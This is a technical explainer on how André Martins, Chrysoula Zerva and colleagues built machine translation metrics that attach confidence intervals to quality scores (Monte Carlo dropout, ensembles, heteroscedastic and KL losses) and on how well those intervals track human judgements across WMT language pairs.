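# Uncertainty-aware evaluation of machine translation by André Martins and colleagues

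## Why a translation score needs a stated confidence

Machine translation evaluation means judging how good an automatic translation is. People do this best, but they are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on metrics, which are programs that score translations. Older metrics, of which BLEU is the best known, count the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a reference, a human translation of the same text. Newer ones are neural networks trained on past human scores. When the work described here began, these neural metrics returned one number per segment (usually a sentence), with no indication of how reliable it was. Between 2021 and 2024, André Martins, Chrysoula Zerva, Taisiya Glushkova and Ricardo Rei built and tested metrics that also return an interval, a range that should contain the human score with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

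Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* with two Russian translations of the sentence "She said, 'That's not going to work.'" The first misreads "going to" as expressing intention, so it means "that's not willing to work". Its human score is −0.815, on a scale where zero is roughly average. The neural metric COMET gives it 0.586, while UA-COMET, the team's modified version, gives it 0.149 with a 95% interval from −0.92 to 1.22. The second translation is correct and has a human score of 0.768. COMET gives it 1.047, and UA-COMET gives it 1.023 with an interval from 0.673 to 1.374.

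UA-COMET's central score for the bad translation is still much too high, but the interval around it is useful. It is three times as wide as the interval for the good translation and just wide enough to include the human score. Someone who saw only the scores, 0.586 and 1.047, would conclude that the first translation is decent and the second is better, even though the first score is very unreliable. The team picked this one pair as an illustration, so it shows what a stated confidence is for but not how often it works.

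Glushkova, Zerva and Martins did the work at the Instituto de Telecomunicações and the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. Rei was at the Instituto Superior Técnico, the research institute INESC-ID and the translation company Unbabel, where Martins also led research. DeepSPIN, a European Research Council project directed by Martins, provided part of the funding. Unbabel combines machine translation with human editors, so it has a practical reason to identify which translations need an editor.

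### From text to score

A metric takes in the source text, the machine translation and a set of references, and returns a number. The set of references may be empty, in which case the task goes by the name of quality estimation. Rei (2024), in *Robust, Interpretable and Efficient MT Evaluation with Fine-tuned Metrics*, describes how COMET gets from the text to the number. A language model with prior training on many languages converts the source, the translation and the reference, each separately, into vectors. COMET blends the vectors from the model's different layers using learned weights and averages them over the sentence. That leaves one vector for each text: s for the source, h for the machine translation, r for the reference. COMET then joins six pieces into one long vector:

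x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the bars give the absolute difference between matching entries. These products and differences highlight where the translation differs from the source or the reference. A small neural network turns x into the score, and training adjusts the model to minimise the mean squared difference between its scores and the human ones.

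Ordinary COMET is trained to minimise squared error, which amounts to assuming that the noise in the human scores has the same variance for every segment, as Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation*. It has no way to indicate that one sentence is harder to judge than another.

The type of human score used in training also affects what the metric learns. In direct assessment (DA), an annotator sees the source and the translation and uses a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveys the meaning. DA is quick and annotators need little training, which suits the large yearly campaigns of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), but the scores are notoriously inconsistent between annotators.

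Multidimensional quality metrics (MQM) ask for more. The annotator marks each error in the text and gives it a category and a severity, and a formula adds up the penalties. Google's version is

MQM = minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × non-translations,

with at most five errors per segment, where a "non-translation" is so bad that the annotator can barely understand it. Unbabel's version gives critical errors a weight of 10, divides the total penalty by the sentence length, multiplies by 100 and subtracts the result from 100. A twenty-word translation with one major and one minor error therefore scores 6 under Google's formula, where 0 is perfect, and 70 under Unbabel's, where 100 is.

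The human translation error rate (HTER) instead measures how much correction a machine translation needs. A professional corrects the translation with as few changes as possible, and HTER is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the corrected version. For example, nine edits and a corrected version of 22 words give an HTER of 0.41. Glushkova and colleagues suggest that HTER is less subjective than a quality judgement and therefore less noisy.

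The scales differ in range and even in direction, so the team standardizes the metric's predictions and the human scores before comparing them. A direct assessment (DA) score given on a slider from 0 to 100 can therefore become −0.815.

### Where the errors come from

Glushkova and colleagues list four reasons why a learned metric goes wrong. Human scores are noisy because annotators disagree, and averaging more judgements costs money. References can be poor, or too few to represent the many correct ways of translating a sentence. Good translations are often non-literal, and a metric may fail to connect them with the reference and treat them as if the translation system had made something up. Finally, the text may come from a domain absent from the training data. For example, the MQM collection that Rei used for COMET holds about 56,500 examples, from three language pairs and only two domains,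 news and TED talks.

The team counts noisy scores and inadequate references as sources of data (aleatoric) uncertainty, and non-literal translations and unfamiliar text as sources of model (epistemic) uncertainty. Zerva and colleagues define the two more precisely. Data uncertainty comes from noise in the observed data, and further training cannot remove it. Model uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and it would shrink to zero with unlimited data and a suitable model. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Someone should replace a bad reference, whereas a metric that has never seen medical text needs medical examples.

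Model uncertainty and data uncertainty overlap more than their definitions suggest. A free translation, which is a case of model uncertainty, is hard to score partly because the available reference is worded differently, and a shortage of references is a source of data uncertainty. A second reference may also remove uncertainty that more training would not, so "irreducible" here has to mean irreducible given the available inputs. The different sources add up in any single prediction, and the 2021 method does not try to separate them. It treats the human score as a random quantity and predicts a distribution for it by scoring the same segment repeatedly with slightly different versions of one metric, produced by Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble.

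### What a stated confidence is for

Rei separates two uses of automatic evaluation. During development, engineers compare whole systems over a test set, with references available. After deployment, someone has to judge each translation as it is produced, without a reference. Neural metrics are fairly good at comparing systems, but their scores for single segments are much less dependable, and evaluation after deployment uses only those scores.

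Serious mistakes are the obvious worry. Rei (2022), in *Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, a set of lecture slides, shows a mistranslation of "food poisoning" as the sort of error that can have serious consequences. If a metric scores such a translation well, a single number offers no second chance to catch it. A distribution does, because it yields the probability that the true quality lies below any chosen threshold χ:

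F(χ) = P(human score ≤ χ)

In the Russian example, UA-COMET assumes a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so its interval for the bad translation implies a standard deviation of about 0.55 and a probability of about 39% that the human score is below zero. For the good translation, that probability is almost nil. If a company sends an editor only translations that score below zero, both of these pass, even with UA-COMET's improved central scores. If it instead sends any translation with more than a 10% risk of a human score below zero, the editor gets the bad one but not the good one. The company still has to decide where to put the threshold and how much risk to tolerate.

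Glushkova and colleagues also mention that developers comparing translation systems can use distributions instead of single scores to ask how confident they can be that one system beats another.

Martins's own descriptions of the aim are brief. *DeepSPIN*, an overview of the project by Martins, Peters and colleagues (2022), describes the 2021 work as a framework that "endows COMET with confidence intervals". In CMU Portugal's *Industry Partner Interview*, Martins said that Unbabel's quality estimation systems "estimate how reliable a translation is before sending it to the customer", which concerns the reliability of the translation, not of the score. In a 2019 essay in Portuguese for the Lisbon arts foundation Culturgest, Martins argued that the most imminent dangers of AI would come from people who overrate the technology and fail to understand its errors and biases, not from superintelligence,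 but did not connect this to translation metrics. Zerva makes the case for confidence estimates more directly in the abstract of a University of Manchester talk, *Uncertainty in NLP & beyond*, which calls them a key step towards reliable language models.

### Five measures of a stated confidence

An interval is a prediction and can be wrong, so it also needs checking. Glushkova and colleagues use five measures. In the formulas below, each of n segments has a human score y, a predicted score μ and a stated standard deviation σ.

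The accuracy correlation, which the team calls the predictive Pearson score (PPS), ignores confidence altogether. It checks that adding intervals has not made the scores worse:

PPS = corr(y, μ)

The error correlation, or uncertainty Pearson score (UPS), compares the stated uncertainty with the size of the actual error:

UPS = corr(|y − μ|, σ)

A high UPS means that wide intervals go with large errors. Glushkova and colleagues warn that high values are hard to reach, and chance is one reason. Even if σ were exactly right for every segment, Gaussian errors would still vary, and some would be small where a large one was likely. UPS therefore could not exceed about 0.80, and if σ typically varied by half its average value, the limit would be about 0.51. Glushkova and colleagues give a different reason, that a metric with a very high UPS could correct its own predictions. That is a little too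 strong, since σ gives the size of an error but not its direction.

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on coverage, the share of human scores that fall inside the stated intervals. At 90% confidence, coverage should be 90%. ECE is the average gap over M confidence levels γ, and the team uses M = 100:

ECE = (1/M) Σ |coverage(γ) − γ|

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the predicted distribution, reads off the density p that it assigns to the actual human score, and averages:

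NLL = −(1/n) Σ log p(y)

Lower scores on this measure are better. With a Gaussian, a prediction that is off by 1 scores 1.4 if σ is 1 and 11.8 if σ is 0.2. A prediction that is exactly right scores 0.9 if σ is 1 and −0.7 if σ is 0.2. The measure therefore penalizes confident mistakes much more than needless caution.

Sharpness is the average predicted variance:

Sharpness = (1/n) Σ σ²

Despite the name, a lower value means narrower intervals.

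The team needs all of these because a metric can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help with individual translations. In an invented example, two metrics give the same scores to ten segments and therefore make the same errors. The first attaches the same 90% interval to every segment, while the second uses a narrow interval for five segments and a wide one for the other five.

| Segment | Size of error | Equal interval | Score inside? | Varied interval | Score inside? |
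|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | ±0.80 | yes | ±0.35 | yes |
| 2 | 0.09 | ±0.80 | yes | ±1.00 | yes |
| 3 | 0.16 | ±0.80 | yes | ±0.35 | yes |
| 4 | 0.23 | ±0.80 | yes | ±0.35 | yes |
| 5 | 0.30 | ±0.80 | yes | ±0.35 | yes |
| 6 | 0.38 | ±0.80 | yes | ±0.35 | no |
| 7 | 0.47 | ±0.80 | yes | ±1.00 | yes |
| 8 | 0.58 | ±0.80 | yes | ±1.00 | yes |
| 9 | 0.72 | ±0.80 | yes | ±1.00 | yes |
| 10 | 0.98 | ±0.80 | no | ±1.00 | yes |

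Both metrics' 90% intervals contain nine out of ten scores, as they should. When we repeat the check with Gaussian intervals at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, the equal-width metric has the right coverage at every level, so its ECE is 0. The varied-width metric has an ECE of 0.13, so the equal-width metric is better if we judge by calibration alone.

But the equal-width metric's intervals can't help an editor with time to check five translations decide which scores to distrust. Calculating each segment's probability of falling below a threshold doesn't help either, because when every σ is the same, ranking segments by that probability gives the same order as ranking them by score. The varied metric gives wide intervals to five segments, including the four with the largest errors. Its UPS is 0.61, while the equal-width metric's is zero. It also does better on NLL (0.52 against 0.70) and sharpness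 (0.21 against 0.24).

Glushkova and colleagues use an equal-width metric as a baseline. They take COMET's ordinary score and give every segment the same variance, the mean squared error on a validation set. The baseline takes almost no computation and its UPS is zero by construction, but they found it "surprisingly strong" on several of the other measures.

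## Getting an interval from repeated scores

Glushkova and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the spread of COMET's repeated scores, without changing its design. Their method therefore works with any metric that developers can retrain or slightly alter.

### Collecting the scores

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any few of them. Developers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, so each run uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different score. The team runs COMET 100 times on every segment, with each unit having a 10% chance of being off in each run. Higher dropout rates did not improve the results.

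Gal and Ghahramani (2015) give the theory behind the technique in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They interpret the repeated runs as an approximation to Bayesian averaging, which bases a prediction on many plausible settings of the network's weights instead of one. On this view, dropout belongs before every layer of weights, because skipping it before a layer amounts to treating that layer's weights as certain.

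Glushkova and colleagues also found that they needed dropout throughout COMET. It was ineffective when they applied it only to the layers on top of the language model, which average the vectors and turn them into a score. They give no reason, but COMET's structure suggests one. With dropout only in the top layers, the language model produces the same vectors for the source, the translation and the reference in every run. The scores can then vary only with how the top layers weigh those vectors, not with how the language model represents the sentences, which is where a misreading of "going to" would occur.

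Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, supply another reason. They work out the simplest case, a single layer of K weights trained with dropout rate p to predict values that average ȳ. The variance across runs is

Var = K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

This variance grows with the square of the predicted value, so high scores get wide intervals merely because they are high. The effect is strongest when dropout comes just before the last layer.

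The formula also leaves out the number of training examples and the noise in them. With 500 weights and an average value of 10, raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 quadruples the variance, from 0.05 to 0.20, but adding training data would not change it. Model uncertainty should shrink as training data grows, so the spread of dropout scores is only a rough measure of that uncertainty, and the spread's absolute size means little until someone adjusts it.

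Glushkova and colleagues cite two papers in support of dropout in all layers, one by Verdoja and Kyrki and the other *Bayesian SegNet* (Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla, 2015), a study of image labelling. Both support using dropout beyond the top layers, but neither quite recommends it in every layer. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest limiting it to the inner parts of a network. In *Bayesian SegNet*, dropout after every unit hurt performance, so the final model has it only in the central units.

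To choose the number of runs, the team tried every multiple of 25 up to 200 on English-German data. Error correlation (UPS) rose only from 0.200 with 25 runs to 0.206 with 100 and 0.210 with 200. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) fell from 1.346 to 1.323 at 100 runs and then stayed almost level. Sampling theory predicts this sort of levelling off. For Gaussian scores, the typical error in an estimate of σ is about 14% with 25 runs and 7% with 100. On these figures, 25 runs would have done nearly as well as 100.

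Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, repeated the experiment on WMT data from 2023, using a COMET model that needs no reference. Error correlation rose from 0.201 with two runs to 0.301 with ten and 0.333 with 100, so most of the gain again came within the first ten runs. But the average of 100 dropout runs correlated less well with human scores than a single ordinary run did (0.281 against 0.327), because dropout blocks part of the information in the network. Taking the score from an ordinary run and only the spread from dropout restored the accuracy but cut the error correlation to 0.134. In the 2021 experiments, dropout had barely reduced accuracy.

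A deep ensemble replaces the dropout runs with separately trained copies of the metric. The team trained four new copies from different random starts and added the public COMET model as a fifth. Each has 583 million parameters, and those that predict direct assessment (DA) scores each took about 34 hours to train on one graphics processor. An estimate of σ from five scores is typically off by about a third, but an ensemble needs far fewer scores than dropout because separately trained copies differ more than dropout runs of one model do.

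### From scores to an interval

The team treats the scores for a segment as draws from a Gaussian distribution, and takes their mean as μ and their variance as σ². The interval is then

μ ± zσ

where z is 1.64 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. The risk that the human score lies below a threshold χ becomes

F(χ) = Φ((χ − μ)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below a value.

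For the bad Russian translation, the 95% interval has a half-width of 1.07, so σ is 1.07/1.96, or about 0.55. Φ(−0.149/0.55) then gives the 39% risk mentioned earlier. The actual human score, −0.815, fell in the lowest 4% of the distribution. For the good translation, σ is 0.35/1.96, or about 0.18, and zero is almost six standard deviations below the central score. Taken literally, that means a risk of about one in 200 million, but annotators make mistakes far more often than that.

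The team also tried percentile intervals, which take the middle portion of the 100 dropout scores without assuming the scores follow a particular distribution. Their calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.013 to 0.030 across nine language pairs, slightly worse than the Gaussian intervals, which ranged from 0.011 to 0.024. The Gaussian also gives a probability for any threshold, so the team kept it.

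The raw σ still needs correcting. It depends on the dropout rate, the number of runs and the language pair, and it reflects only how much COMET's own scores vary. Annotators' inconsistency does not enter into it. The team therefore adjusts every variance with the same formula,

σ² → ασ² + β

and chooses α and β to minimise ECE on held-out segments with human scores. Here α stretches or shrinks all the variances in proportion, while β adds the same amount to each, which can make up for noise that the repeated scores miss.

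Suppose two segments have raw variances of 0.02 and 0.06, and the best fit is α = 5 and β = 0.3. The corrected variances are then 0.4 and 0.6. Both intervals become much wider, but the second is now only 22% wider than the first, down from 73%. If α were zero, all intervals would have the same width, as in the team's fixed-variance baseline.

As long as α is positive, the correction keeps the segments in the same order from most to least certain. It can repair coverage, but if the raw spread was unrelated to the errors, the corrected spread will be too. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi and colleagues (2019) tested a similar recalibration on artificial data. Afterwards, even uncertainties they had assigned at random looked almost exactly as well calibrated as those a network had learned.

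### How the intervals performed

The main test used DA scores from the 2020 WMT campaign (WMT20) for nine language pairs, with up to 16 translation systems per pair. COMET was trained on DA scores from 2017 to 2019, as Rei reports. The team then tested the same metric against MQM scores for two of the pairs. They also tested a version trained on HTER against QT21, a collection of corrected translations in four language pairs.

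For each test, the team split the data into five parts, with no document in more than one. They used four parts to standardize the scores and fit α and β, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. The correction therefore came from the same collection and the same translation systems as the test segments. A company that moves to a new kind of text would need to collect human scores first to have the same advantage.

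On English-German DA scores, ECE was 0.014 for dropout, 0.023 for the ensemble and 0.079 for the baseline. Both methods also beat the baseline on every other language pair. The comparison slightly favours them, though, because the team chose α and β to minimise ECE but chose the baseline's constant variance to minimise NLL.

On NLL the baseline does much better, as the DA results show.

| Language pair | UPS, dropout | UPS, ensemble | NLL, dropout | NLL, ensemble | NLL, baseline |
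|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | 0.284 | 0.246 | 1.330 | 1.364 | 1.337 |
| English-Chinese | 0.064 | 0.477 | 1.779 | 1.435 | 1.570 |
| English-Tamil | 0.015 | 0.068 | 1.226 | 1.200 | 1.237 |
| Chinese-English | 0.109 | 0.174 | 1.628 | 1.591 | 1.580 |
| English-Japanese | 0.165 | 0.093 | 1.237 | 1.225 | 1.259 |
| English-Czech | 0.207 | 0.163 | 1.163 | 1.100 | 1.172 |
| English-Russian | 0.142 | 0.139 | 1.378 | 1.320 | 1.383 |
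| English-Polish | 0.199 | 0.176 | 1.275 | 1.224 | 1.301 |
| English-Inuktitut | 0.223 | 0.319 | 1.600 | 1.682 | 1.594 |

Glushkova and colleagues describe the improvement over the baseline as consistent except for NLL on Chinese-English and English-Inuktitut. The baseline has better NLL than both methods on those two pairs, but it also beats the ensemble on English-German and dropout on English-Chinese. On HTER, it has the best NLL in three of the four language pairs.

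Standardization helps explain the poor result for English-Chinese. When predictions and human scores both have a variance of 1, the mean squared error is 2(1 − PPS), where PPS is the accuracy correlation. Dropout's PPS on English-Chinese is 0.333, which implies a mean squared error of 1.33, but its average predicted variance is only 0.70. Such narrow intervals can still have roughly the right coverage if most errors are small and a few are very large, but those few large errors raise the NLL. Zerva and Martins later found in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024) that most such methods underestimate uncertainty.

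The intervals are still wide. On English-German, the average variance for dropout is 0.645, which corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±1.6. Always guessing the average human score would require an interval of about ±2.

Error correlation matters most for deciding which scores to distrust, and it is low on DA. For dropout, it averages 0.16 and ranges from 0.015 on English-Tamil to 0.284 on English-German. The English-Tamil intervals are well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.022, but they barely help identify which scores are wrong. The two methods can also differ sharply. On English-Chinese, the error correlation is 0.477 for the ensemble and 0.064 for dropout.

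Part of the problem is the human scores. If annotators are inconsistent, some large "errors" are theirs, and nothing about the metric will predict them. When the team replaced DA with the more careful MQM scores, dropout's error correlation rose from 0.284 to 0.409 on English-German and from 0.109 to 0.309 on Chinese-English, although COMET had never trained on MQM. The English-German correlation rose even though COMET's accuracy fell from 0.576 to 0.452. On HTER, dropout's error correlation was between 0.376 and 0.475 for three language pairs, but only 0.173 for English-Czech.

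Neither method is better overall. On DA the ensemble is more accurate for every language pair and usually has narrower intervals. On HTER it is less accurate than ordinary COMET, with a PPS of 0.703 against 0.761 on English-German. The retrained copies may have been weaker, since the 2021 paper lists a smaller language model for them than Rei gives for the original HTER metric.

The team prefers dropout because it avoids training several models, but dropout takes longer when scoring large numbers of translations. Rei timed a COMET model at about 31 seconds per 1,000 segments on an older graphics card. At that speed, scoring 1,000 segments takes under three minutes with an ensemble of five and about 52 minutes with 100 dropout runs. Zerva and colleagues later cited the time and memory that both methods take as one reason to look for alternatives.

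### Adding references

More references should make a metric more certain. The team tested this on WMT20's English-German data, which has three human references per sentence: A and B, which translators wrote independently, and P, which paraphrases A as heavily as possible. COMET accepts one reference at a time, so the team did 100 dropout runs with each reference, averaged the scores across references, and computed μ and σ from the 100 averages.

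Averaging reduces variance because the scores for different references do not rise and fall exactly together. If each has variance v and any two have correlation ρ, the average over k references has variance

v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

With ρ = 0.7 and three references, that is 0.8v. If the references were identical, ρ would be 1 and nothing would change.

In the experiment, sharpness fell from 0.825 with one reference picked at random to 0.756 with two and 0.702 with all three. The scores also became more accurate, with PPS rising from 0.402 to 0.455, so narrower intervals were enough to cover the human scores. The formula is probably not the main reason the intervals narrowed, because the team corrects the variances afterwards and a larger α would undo any uniform shrinkage. Error correlation barely moved, from 0.355 to 0.351, so the extra references didn't make it easier to tell which scores were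 wrong.

The quality of the references mattered as much as their number. Reference A alone gave a PPS of 0.452 and a sharpness of 0.674, making it about as accurate as all three references together, with narrower intervals. The paraphrase alone gave 0.391 and 0.783. A and B together were the most accurate combination, with a PPS of 0.471, and adding the paraphrase made the results worse. The team recommends combining all the references when their quality is unknown, and the results support this as a way to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one.

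### Finding the worst translations

The last experiment in the 2021 paper tests picking out seriously bad translations for an editor, the use that matters most after deployment. The team took English-German translations with MQM scores from three annotators, averaged the scores and divided them by the length of the translation. The targets were the worst 2% of 5,049 test segments, or about 100 translations. Dividing by length brings short headlines to the top of the list. Five of the worst translations are versions of one headline, "Vulnerable Dems air impeachment concerns to Pelosi", so the targets are less varied than one would expect from 100 translations. Three of the five render the verb "air" as *Luft*, the German for the air we breathe.

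No human reference is available in this situation, so the team used translations by Prism, a multilingual translation model that had not taken part in WMT20, as pseudo-references. They ranked the segments separately by COMET's ordinary score, by the mean of the dropout runs, and by the risk F(χ), with χ tuned on separate data. For each ranking, they counted how many of the targets were among the first N segments.

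Ranking by risk found more of the worst translations than either ranking by score. Glushkova and colleagues report that its recall (the share of targets it flags) pulls ahead as N grows, while its precision (the share of flagged segments that are targets) is better especially when N is small. Both reflect the same result, since recall is the number of hits divided by the number of targets, and precision is the same number divided by N.

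The advantage in recall shrank as the team widened the definition of a critical error from the worst 1% to the worst 20%. This may follow from the risk formula. Suppose one translation scores −0.2 with σ = 0.5, and another scores higher, at 0.1, with σ = 0.9. The risk of disastrous quality, below −2, is about 0.02% for the first and 1% for the second, so ranking by risk sends the second to the editor first, while ranking by score sends the first. With a threshold of 0, the risks are 66% and 46%, so both rankings send the first translation to the editor first.

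## Telling noisy data from gaps in the model's knowledge

A wide interval gives a developer reason not to trust a score, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a bad reference or a gap in the metric's training. The spread of repeated scores doesn't distinguish between these causes, and it can miss both.

When annotators disagree widely about a certain type of sentence, each copy of COMET in an ensemble learns to predict their average score, because it is trained to minimise squared error. With enough examples, the copies converge on that average, so they give similar predictions on the very segments where a human score is hardest to predict. They can also give similar predictions on unfamiliar text, because they start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same human scores, and so share the same gaps. Calibration doesn't help, since it adds the same allowance for noise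 to every segment.

In an English-German example, Zerva and colleagues score one good translation twice, first against a reference full of errors and then against a flawless one identical to the translation. Dropout produces a wider interval with the flawless reference than with the faulty one. They instead train COMET to predict its own uncertainty.

### Learning the noise

Heteroscedastic regression trains a model to predict a variance for each input along with the score. The team changed COMET's last layer so that it outputs two numbers, μ and log σ² (the logarithm keeps the variance positive). For a human score y, the loss is

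L = (y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

This is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, minus a constant. A large variance shrinks the first term, which penalizes error. But it also increases the second term, so the metric can't minimize the loss just by predicting a large variance for every segment. If the error is 1, the loss is 1.31 with σ² = 0.25, 0.50 with σ² = 1 and 0.82 with σ² = 4. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, or the average squared error over many similar segments, so the metric can learn the variances without labels for them.

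Dividing by σ² also changes how the metric learns to score. For the same error, a segment with a variance of 4 affects μ a quarter as much as one with a variance of 1, so unreliable human scores distort the metric less.

When several annotators have scored the same segment, their disagreement is direct evidence of noise. The team's second loss uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the annotators' scores have mean m and variance s², then

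KL = [(m − μ)² + s²] / 2σ² + ½ log(σ²/s²) − ½

The loss is zero when the metric predicts both m and s² exactly. As s² approaches zero, the numerator becomes the plain squared error, and the only other difference from the heteroscedastic loss is a term that doesn't depend on the metric's output, so training works the same way. But the KL loss needs data on disagreement, which is much scarcer. WMT's DA scores don't include it, so the team trained this version only on the 2020 MQM scores, which cover English-German and Chinese-English.

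### Adding what the metric doesn't know

Both losses aim at data uncertainty. To include model uncertainty, the team ran the heteroscedastic model 100 times with dropout, so that each run gave a score and a variance, and added two quantities:

total variance = variance of the scores + average of the variances

If three runs give scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with variances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the total variance is about 0.43. This is the sum of the variance of the scores (about 0.027), which is supposed to be model uncertainty, and the average of the three variances (0.4), which is supposed to be data uncertainty.

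Direct uncertainty prediction (DUP) uses two models and two datasets. The team trained an ordinary COMET on the first dataset and had it score the second, which it had not seen. The size of each error, e = |y − μ|, became the target for a second COMET model, which receives the same texts plus the first model's score and predicts ê. Its loss has the same form as before:

L = e² / 2ê² + ½ log ê²

The datasets must not overlap, because a model's errors on its own training data are smaller than its errors on new text.

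### How well the predictions track the errors

The team compared the methods on DA scores for 16 language pairs and on MQM scores for three, after a round of training on the previous year's MQM scores. The main measure was error correlation.

| Method | WMT20 DA | WMT21 MQM | Model runs per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.106 | 0.179 | 100 |
| Ensemble | 0.134 | 0.128 | 5 |
| Heteroscedastic | 0.177 | 0.307 | 1 |
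| Heteroscedastic with dropout | 0.254 | 0.311 | 100 |
| KL | – | 0.296 | 1 |
| DUP | 0.182 | 0.285 | 2 |

The ensemble also takes five times as long to train. The heteroscedastic and KL models need about as much computation as ordinary COMET, and DUP needs somewhat more because it uses a second model.

Most of the heteroscedastic model's lead over dropout on DA comes from English-Chinese, where its error correlation is 0.728, against 0.083 for dropout. Its simple average over the other 15 pairs is about 0.13, against about 0.11 for dropout, and dropout is ahead on seven of them, including English-German and English-Russian. Combining the two methods beats dropout alone on every pair, but it needs 100 runs and lowers average accuracy from 0.444 to 0.429.

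The DA comparison also favours DUP. Its second model trained on the part of the 2020 data that the other methods used only for calibration, so only DUP learned from the campaign that supplied the test segments. Even so, it barely beat the heteroscedastic model. The heteroscedastic model's accuracy matches ordinary COMET's to three decimals on all 16 language pairs. Separately trained networks would be very unlikely to match so closely, so the team may have paired COMET's ordinary score with the heteroscedastic model's variance.

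The MQM results depend heavily on the extra round of training. When the team repeated the test with models trained only on DA scores, the heteroscedastic model lost its advantage.

| Language pair | Dropout, DA only | Heteroscedastic, DA only | Dropout, with MQM | Heteroscedastic, with MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | 0.134 | 0.094 | 0.132 | 0.236 |
| Chinese-English | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.253 | 0.365 |
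| English-Russian | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.308 |

Adding dropout to the heteroscedastic model gave worse results, with slightly negative correlations on Chinese-English and English-Russian. A learned variance seems specific to the kind of human score it was learned from. It does carry over between languages, since English-Russian improved even though the MQM training data didn't include that pair.

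The team also tried other metrics on the DA data. With BLEURT, a neural metric that compares the translation only with the reference, the heteroscedastic model (0.285) did no better than dropout (0.287), while DUP reached 0.374. The team concluded that a metric needs the source text to learn which references are noisy. With UniTE, which also uses the source, both new methods again beat dropout.

### Bad references and unfamiliar text

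Error correlation can't show whether a method has identified the right cause, so Zerva and colleagues ran two further tests.

The first test uses English-German segments from 2021, each with four references that an annotator had scored with MQM. The team took the best and worst reference for each segment and kept the pairs that differed by at least 10 points, or roughly two major errors. They then scored the same translation against each reference and counted how often the uncertainty was lower with the better one. This happened much more often with the heteroscedastic and KL models than with dropout, the ensemble or DUP, and adding dropout to the heteroscedastic model helped slightly.

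This is good evidence that the learned variance responds to bad references. DUP's poor result is harder to interpret. A bad reference should make COMET's score less accurate, so DUP, which predicts the total error, should predict a larger error. Its failure to do so is a weakness and doesn't show that it has isolated model uncertainty.

The second test moves from news, which the models were trained on, to TED talks. A metric that can detect unfamiliar text should produce wider intervals here. On English-German and English-Russian, DUP's average variance rose, the heteroscedastic model's stayed about the same, and dropout's fell. DUP's variance did not rise on Chinese-English. The team suspected that this was because DUP learns total error and this pair has noisier data, but they did not test the explanation.

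A more basic problem with the test is that the TED talks don't seem to have been harder for COMET than news. For English-German, its accuracy correlation was 0.526 on the talks and 0.342 on news. For English-Russian, it was 0.436 on the talks and 0.340 on news. Correlations from different test sets aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on how much the translations vary in quality. Still, these figures give no reason to want wider intervals on the two language pairs where DUP produced them, and dropout's narrower intervals may have been appropriate.

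Recalibration can also reverse the result. After the team recalibrated on part of the TED data, DUP's average variance for English-Russian was 0.300, down from 0.608 on news, while the ensemble's was 0.346, up from 0.100. Other models also tracked individual errors on the talks better than DUP did. The heteroscedastic model with dropout had the highest error correlation on English-German (0.401) and English-Russian (0.293), and the heteroscedastic model alone had the highest on Chinese-English (0.378).

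### Can the two kinds be separated at all?

In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), De Jong and colleagues say that separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires an estimate of data uncertainty that rises with noise but not with a lack of training data, and an estimate of model uncertainty that does the reverse. They warn of a "Total Uncertainty Trap", in which a measure of total uncertainty passes any test that checks only for the expected rise, because it rises with both sources. DUP's training target is such a measure. The general method behind DUP defines model uncertainty as the expected error minus the error even a perfect model would make, but the translation version leaves out the subtraction.

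The heteroscedastic variance has the opposite problem. Suppose the true average human score for some kind of segment is f and the noise around it has variance v. The variance that minimises the loss is then

σ² = v + (f − μ)²

The second part is the metric's own error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this with an ensemble fitted to an artificial curve. Where the curve was hard to learn and the data had almost no noise, the ensemble's estimates were high for data uncertainty and low for model uncertainty, the reverse of the truth. They also trained 200 models on 20 fresh datasets and found that an ordinary ensemble doesn't capture how predictions vary from one training dataset to another. They recommend treating estimates of model uncertainty as lower bounds.

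The KL loss also mixes the model's error into its estimate of annotator disagreement, because the best variance for a predicted mean μ is s² + (m − μ)², where m and s² are the mean and variance of the annotators' scores. Its advantage is that s² is known during training, so a developer can check how much of the predicted variance comes from disagreement.

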